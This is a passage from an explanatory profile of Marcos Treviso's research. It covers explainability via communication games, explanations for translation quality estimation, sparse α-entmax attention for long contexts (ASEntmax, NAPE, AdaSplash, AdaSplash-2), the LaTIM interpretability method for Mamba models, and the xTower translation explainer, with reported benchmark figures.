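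Training on the pairs made the film review model slightly more robust. Accuracy on reviews from four other sources rose by 0.8 to 1.3 points, which is roughly how much it varied between training runs. On a version of IMDB that people had rewritten to flip the labels, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 89.7%, compared with 90.4% when training with human counterfactuals. On SNLI, accuracy rose from 73.7% to 75.5% on a deliberately hard subset but fell from 71.1% to 67.0% on examples that people had revised by hand. This drop did not occur when the counterfactuals were simply added to the training data.

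The rationales also became closer to human markings, with agreement on film reviews rising from 0.673 to 0.690 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Treviso and colleagues introduced an automatic test of counterfactual simulability too. An editor rewrites only the words in the rationale, and the score is how often the classifier's label changes. This score rose from 81.2% to 86.4% on film reviews, but only from 70.0% to 70.7% on SNLI. The film review gain is less surprising given that the model had trained on texts from the same kind of editor.

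### Learning to Scaffold

*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) prevents private codes more neatly, by giving the student explanations only during training and testing how well it predicts the teacher's outputs without them. The student learns to match both the teacher's predictions and its explanations, and the explainer is adjusted to improve the student's later predictions. A transformer has many attention heads, each computing its own set of weights. The explainer learns which heads to use, and sparsemax gives most heads a weight of zero. With 1,000 film reviews for training, the student matched the teacher on 92.6% of new reviews, compared with 85.7% for the best fixed explainer and 83.4% without explanations. The learned explanations also agreed with human markings almost as well as the best single head chosen using those markings (0.73 against 0.75). The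 advantage was much smaller on images, and on translation quality a simple gradient method did slightly better with the largest training set. Fernandes and colleagues warn against judging explanations by simulability alone.

### Finding translation errors

Quality estimation is convenient for testing explanations. If a model gives a translation a low score, the explanation should identify the mistranslated words, which professional translators or other annotators have already marked in many datasets. In a 2021 shared task, teams had to use explanations to find these errors, and one track was for systems that had not been trained on word-level labels.

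For that track, Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021) compared several methods in *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task*. The best was to multiply each attention weight by the length (norm) of the word's value vector. A large weight on a tiny vector contributes little, so the weight alone would overstate that word's importance. When word-level labels were available, the model's error probabilities for each word worked better than any explanation.

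The next year's entry was CometKiwi, which combined OpenKiwi with Unbabel's COMET system for scoring translations. In *CometKiwi*, Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) replaced the length of the value vector with the length of its gradient, which reflects how much the vector affects the final score. Their explanations were the best for seven of nine language pairs. In their own tests, however, most of the improvement came from averaging several attention heads. On the data with expert error markings, the new formula raised the combined score from 0.510 to 0.524, and averaging raised it to 0.563. Treviso also co-authored *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023), which reports that the successor system came first among multilingual systems in every task it entered.

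In *The Inside Story* (2023), Rei, Guerreiro, Treviso and colleagues applied the same methods to COMET and UniTE, two systems that score a translation by comparing it with a human reference. They checked the explanations against errors that experts had marked in three language pairs. For UniTE, attention combined with gradients worked best. For COMET, comparing each translated word's vector with those in the reference and looking for words without a close match worked better. The explanations were clearly better than chance, but the highest-ranked words covered only about 35% of the marked errors.

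The explanations identified serious errors more easily. Rei and colleagues generated 2,610 faulty Chinese-to-English translations with invented content, wrong names, wrong numbers or negation errors. Invented content was the easiest to detect. COMET's explanations did poorly on the other three, possibly because it processes the translation and the reference separately and so misses small differences between them. This is consistent with weaknesses other researchers had found in COMET, but the explanation method could also be at fault. Like the shared tasks, the study measures plausibility, meaning agreement with human markings, rather than faithfulness.

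### Explanations that models write themselves

These methods are hard to use on commercial language models whose attention weights and gradients are not public. In 2025 and 2026, researchers working on faithfulness have largely turned to explanations in words, studying whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it reached its answer. Treviso's results on highlighted words don't show whether such written reasoning is faithful.

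The communication game is easier to carry over because it only needs the model's inputs and outputs. In 2023, Treviso proposed giving a large model's written explanation to a smaller model and testing whether the smaller one could predict the answer. Written reasoning often states the answer, so anything that reveals it would first have to be removed. Even then, the smaller model's success would show that the explanation was informative, but not that the large model had reasoned that way.

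## What has Treviso worked on since the doctorate?

Treviso's doctoral thesis used the zeros of sparse attention mainly to explain predictions. Since then, Treviso has mostly used them to help models process long texts with less computation. Because attention scores every pair of words, a text twice as long needs four times as many scores. At 32,000 tokens, that is about a billion scores for each attention head. If most of the weights are zero, a computer could in principle skip much of this work.

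A computer normally has to calculate all the scores to find which α-entmax weights are zero. Treviso first tried to avoid this during the doctorate. In *Predicting Attention Sparsity in Transformers* (2022), Treviso and four co-authors trained a small model, Sparsefinder, to guess the zeros in advance. However, Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins wrote in *ADASPLASH* (2025) that Sparsefinder doesn't scale efficiently to long texts. Treviso was also one of three joint lead authors of *Efficient Methods for Natural Language Processing: A Survey* (2023), an 18-author paper on ways to save data, time, storage and energy.

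### Why softmax loses focus in long texts

Suppose only one word in a text matters, and its score is 5 points above all the others. Softmax gives it 60% of the weight in a text of 100 words but only 0.15% in a text of 100,000 words, because every other word also gets some weight. 1.5-entmax gives exactly zero weight to any word that scores at least 2 points below the top one, so the important word gets all the weight in both texts.

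*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025), which Treviso co-wrote, proves a more general version of this. If the scores stay within fixed limits, the entropy of softmax attention (a measure of how evenly the weight is spread) approaches its maximum as the text gets longer. α-entmax can stay concentrated if the number of words with nonzero weight grows more slowly than the text. But if thousands of words have nearly the same score, α-entmax spreads the weight over them too, so the model still has to learn scores that separate the useful words from the rest.

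α-entmax can also discard too much. The gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to widen in longer texts, simply because there are more scores. For random scores from a bell curve, it grows by roughly 60% between 64 and 65,000 tokens. Useful words may then fall below the threshold. To prevent this, Vasylenko and colleagues multiply the scores $z$ by a factor that depends on the text length $n$:

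$$\text{ASEntmax}(z) = \alpha\text{-entmax}\big((\delta + \beta(\log n)^{\gamma})\,z\big)$$

Each attention head learns how to set β and γ for each word. A negative γ shrinks the scores in long texts, so more words keep some weight, and a positive γ does the opposite.

The team tested this in two ways. They trained small models to look up values in lists of 64 tokens, then gave them much longer lists. They also trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens and tested whether these could find a number hidden in up to 16,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

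| Attention | Look-up, 16K tokens | Look-up, 65K tokens | Hidden number, 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Softmax with length scaling | 90.6 | 26.7 | 75.2 |
| 1.5-entmax | 66.8 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| ASEntmax | 99.0 | 95.3 | 97.4 |

Giving some words zero attention weight was not enough on its own. Plain entmax was worse than softmax on the 16K look-up and almost as bad at finding the hidden number, while length scaling helped softmax a great deal. The best results required both zero weights and length scaling. Keeping only the 32 highest-scoring words scored zero on both look-up tests.

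Zeros seem to matter more for predicting ordinary text. On scientific papers of 16,000 tokens, perplexity was 12.7 with softmax and 12.3 with scaled softmax, but 10.1 with plain entmax and 10.0 with ASEntmax. Some tasks remained too hard for every method, such as sorting a list eight times longer than those in training.

### NAPE and word positions

A model also needs information about word positions. The standard method, RoPE, rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on position. Vasylenko and colleagues instead use NAPE, in which half the attention heads use ALiBi, an older method that lowers a word's score in proportion to its distance. The other half use no position encoding (NoPE), so they can pick out a relevant word at any distance.

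With α-entmax, ALiBi can give distant words exactly zero weight, whereas with softmax their weight shrinks but never reaches zero. For example, if the penalty is 0.01 per word of distance and all words would otherwise score the same, 1.5-entmax gives zero weight to every word 200 or more places back, so the head attends only to a window of recent text. RoPE makes scores rise and fall with distance, which together with α-entmax can leave gaps in the text where a head gives no weight.

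Vasylenko and colleagues found that NAPE was the best position encoding for every kind of attention they tested, including softmax. They call it "a practical default, not a contribution", and an earlier method, Hard-ALiBi, allows the same arrangement.

### AdaSplash

The slow part of α-entmax is the search for its threshold τ. Softmax needs no search, only the total of $e^{s_j}$ over all words, which a computer can add up as it reads the scores in blocks. FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of softmax attention, relies on this to work in the small, fast memory on a graphics processor (GPU) without ever storing the full table of scores.

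α-entmax needs the τ for which

$$f(\tau) = \sum_j \big[(\alpha-1)s_j - \tau\big]_+^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}} - 1 = 0$$

τ determines which words count towards the sum, so the computer can't simply keep a running total. It has to estimate τ, go through all the scores, improve the estimate and repeat. If it hasn't stored the scores, it also has to recalculate them each time.

The older bisection method starts with an interval that must contain τ and keeps halving it. AdaSplash uses Halley's method, which also takes account of the slope $f'$ and curvature $f''$:

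$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau - \frac{2f f'}{2(f')^2 - f f''}$$

This usually gets close to the answer much faster, but it can overshoot. When a step falls outside the interval, AdaSplash takes a bisection step instead. In a test with α = 1.5, the combined method reached the limit of the computer's precision in 3 iterations, while bisection alone took 23.

AdaSplash also divides the table of scores into blocks and finds the ones where every weight is zero. It skips these blocks when computing the output and in the backward pass, the step of training that calculates how to adjust the model.

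When Gonçalves and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on texts of 1,024 tokens, each step took 1.03 seconds with AdaSplash, 7.78 seconds with bisection and 0.98 seconds with softmax and FlashAttention-2. On longer sequences of random data, which the team had set up to be very sparse, AdaSplash was faster than FlashAttention-2. The paper appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and Treviso's CV lists it as a spotlight paper in the top 1%.

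### AdaSplash-2

AdaSplash-2, from April 2026, starts with a much better guess for τ. It makes several passes over the text:

1. It finds the highest score for each word's query and shifts the scores so that the highest is 1. τ must then be between 0 and 1, and any score below 0 can be ignored.
2. It sorts the remaining scores into a histogram, normally with eight bins, and keeps only the counts in fast memory. It then calculates τ as if every score were at the lower edge of its bin.
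3. It corrects this estimate using the exact scores, usually in one or two steps, and records which blocks contain nonzero weights.
4. It computes the output from those blocks alone.

In the earlier example, the scores are 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5, and the sparsemax threshold is 0.4. The first two scores fall into bins that start at 0.875 and 0.75, and the third is too low to affect the threshold. Solving (0.875 − τ) + (0.75 − τ) = 1 gives a first estimate of τ = 0.3125, and one correction with the exact scores gives 0.4. Gonçalves and colleagues prove that the first estimate is always less than one bin width too low and never too high, so it can't exclude a word that should get some weight.

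AdaSplash-2 matches or beats FlashAttention-2 when more than about 60% of the blocks are empty, and it is over twice as fast when nearly all of them are. Most of the speedup comes from the backward pass. The forward pass tends to be slower than with softmax because it has to go through the keys several times.

The speed advantage therefore may not carry over to a finished model, which only needs the forward pass. Gonçalves and colleagues leave a version optimized for that use to future work. They ran all their speed tests on a single A6000 GPU and compared AdaSplash-2 only with FlashAttention-2 and the first AdaSplash. They did not test it against FlashAttention-3, which is available for newer chips, including the H100s they used to train their models. Their timings for different text lengths use the sparsity of one layer, which they chose because it was very sparse, so a whole model would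 probably gain less.

### Does sparse attention improve long-context models?

Gonçalves and colleagues also trained language models with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using texts of up to 32,000 tokens in the last fifth of training. They tested them on two benchmarks. RULER has 13 tasks, such as finding hidden facts and tracking variables through a long text. The in-context learning part of HELMET gives the model many labelled examples in the prompt and asks it to label a new one. These are the average scores at 32,000 tokens:

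| Attention and position encoding | RULER | HELMET in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, RoPE | 27.3 | 38.2 |
| Entmax, RoPE | 23.4 | 39.3 |
| Softmax, NAPE | 36.8 | 46.1 |
| Entmax, NAPE | 39.4 | 62.2 |

On RULER, changing the position encoding helped more than replacing softmax with entmax. Switching softmax from RoPE to NAPE added 9.5 points, and then switching from softmax to entmax added only 2.6. The second gain depends on one task, listing the most frequent words, where entmax scored 45.8 and softmax 3.3. Without that task, softmax with NAPE would be slightly ahead, at 39.6 against 38.9.

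The HELMET result is more convincing, because entmax with NAPE beat softmax with NAPE on all five datasets, by 13 to 19 points. With RoPE, though, entmax was only about one point better on average, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on combining entmax with NAPE.

Developers might not have to train such models from scratch. When the team replaced softmax with entmax in a finished model, its average score on short tasks fell from 53.0 to 42.2, but the score recovered fully after two billion more tokens of training. That model already used NAPE, and Gonçalves and colleagues note that models with other position encodings might need extra adaptation.

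### LaTIM

Mamba models avoid the heavy computation of attention in another way. They process a text one token at a time and store information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size state, so computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. But they have no attention weights, which makes it harder to see which earlier words influenced an output. Treviso had already studied such models for machine translation in 2024 with Hugo Pitorro, Pavlo Vasylenko and Martins.

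Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, introduced a method for measuring this influence. In simplified form, Mamba updates its state $H$ at token $i$ by

$$H_i = A_i \odot H_{i-1} + B_i \odot X_i$$

where $X_i$ is the input, $A_i$ controls how much of the old state remains, $B_i$ controls how much of the new input enters, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. To find what token $j$ contributes to a later output $i$, one can follow its input through all the updates in between. Other researchers had already done this, but their method gives a separate map for every channel of every layer, and a 370-million-parameter Mamba-1 model has 48 layers with at least 1,024 channels each. LaTIM combines the channels into one vector $T_i(x_j)$ for each pair of tokens, so that the layer's output is

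$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} T_i(x_j)$$

The length of $T_i(x_j)$ then measures how much token $j$ contributed.

An exact split is impossible because Mamba mixes a few neighbouring tokens and passes the result through a nonlinear function, SiLU. Applying SiLU to a sum gives a different result from applying it to each part and then adding. LaTIM treats the two as equal, which introduces an error. When Pitorro and Treviso retrained a model without SiLU, the error disappeared, while the translation quality (83.3 against 83.4 on COMET) and the accuracy of the maps hardly changed. The approximation therefore seems good enough, at least for translation.

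In the first test, small models copied a string of 50 tokens, so each copied token should depend mainly on the matching token in the original. On Mamba-2, LaTIM's average precision in finding these pairs was 0.86, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. On Mamba-1, LaTIM's best version scored 0.47, compared with 0.36.

The second test checked whether LaTIM linked translated words to the right source words. For German to English, the smaller Mamba-1 model had an alignment error rate of 0.46 with LaTIM, 0.84 with the earlier Mamba-Attention method and 0.50 with another method, MambaLRP. But the LaTIM figure comes from the best single layer, and choosing that layer requires knowing the correct alignments. MambaLRP combines all layers, and the version of LaTIM that does the same had an error rate of 0.68. The test also measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since a model could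 translate a word correctly by relying on other parts of the sentence.

The conference's record of Pitorro and Treviso's paper confirms that it won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL 2025.

### xTower

Treviso's earlier work on translation highlighted the words that were probably wrong. *xTower* (Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2024) went further by introducing a language model that explains each error and then corrects the translation. For example, if "avalanche beacons" were translated into German as "Lawinenschilder", a good explanation would say that the German word means "avalanche signs" and that beacons are devices for finding people under snow.

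xTower has 13 billion parameters and is based on Tower, an open model for translation. It doesn't find the errors itself. People or another system, xCOMET, first mark them and rate each as minor or major. The team trained xTower on explanations and corrections that GPT-4 had written for 33,442 translations with errors marked by people.

Annotators rated how well xTower's explanations related to the marked errors, on a scale from 0 to 6. The averages were 4.4 for English to German and 4.3 for Chinese to English when people had marked the errors, but 3.5 and 3.4 when xCOMET had. xCOMET often marks correct text as wrong. In those cases, xTower sometimes explained that the text was fine, but at other times it described an error that didn't exist. In the team's closer analysis, about 41% of explanations had an average rating below 4.

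Annotators also found the explanations more useful for understanding an error (4.6 and 4.4) than for fixing it (3.9 and 3.3). These scores are somewhat inflated because the team included only errors marked by people and left out examples with low ratings in the first test.

The corrections improved the translations. When xCOMET marked the errors, the average COMET score rose from 78.4 to 81.3 for English to German and by about one point for Hebrew to English and Chinese to English. Treviso and colleagues cite research suggesting that people would agree with a one-point improvement about 90% of the time. xTower tended to make good translations worse, so the team also tried keeping the original whenever CometKiwi rated it highly. This raised the English-to-German score to 82.2.

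GPT-3.5 scored 82.7 by translating the English again, without being given the first translation or its errors. It also beat xTower's corrections in the other two language pairs. Even in 2024, someone who only wanted a better translation could more simply have gotten a new one from a stronger model, but they wouldn't have learned what was wrong with the old one.
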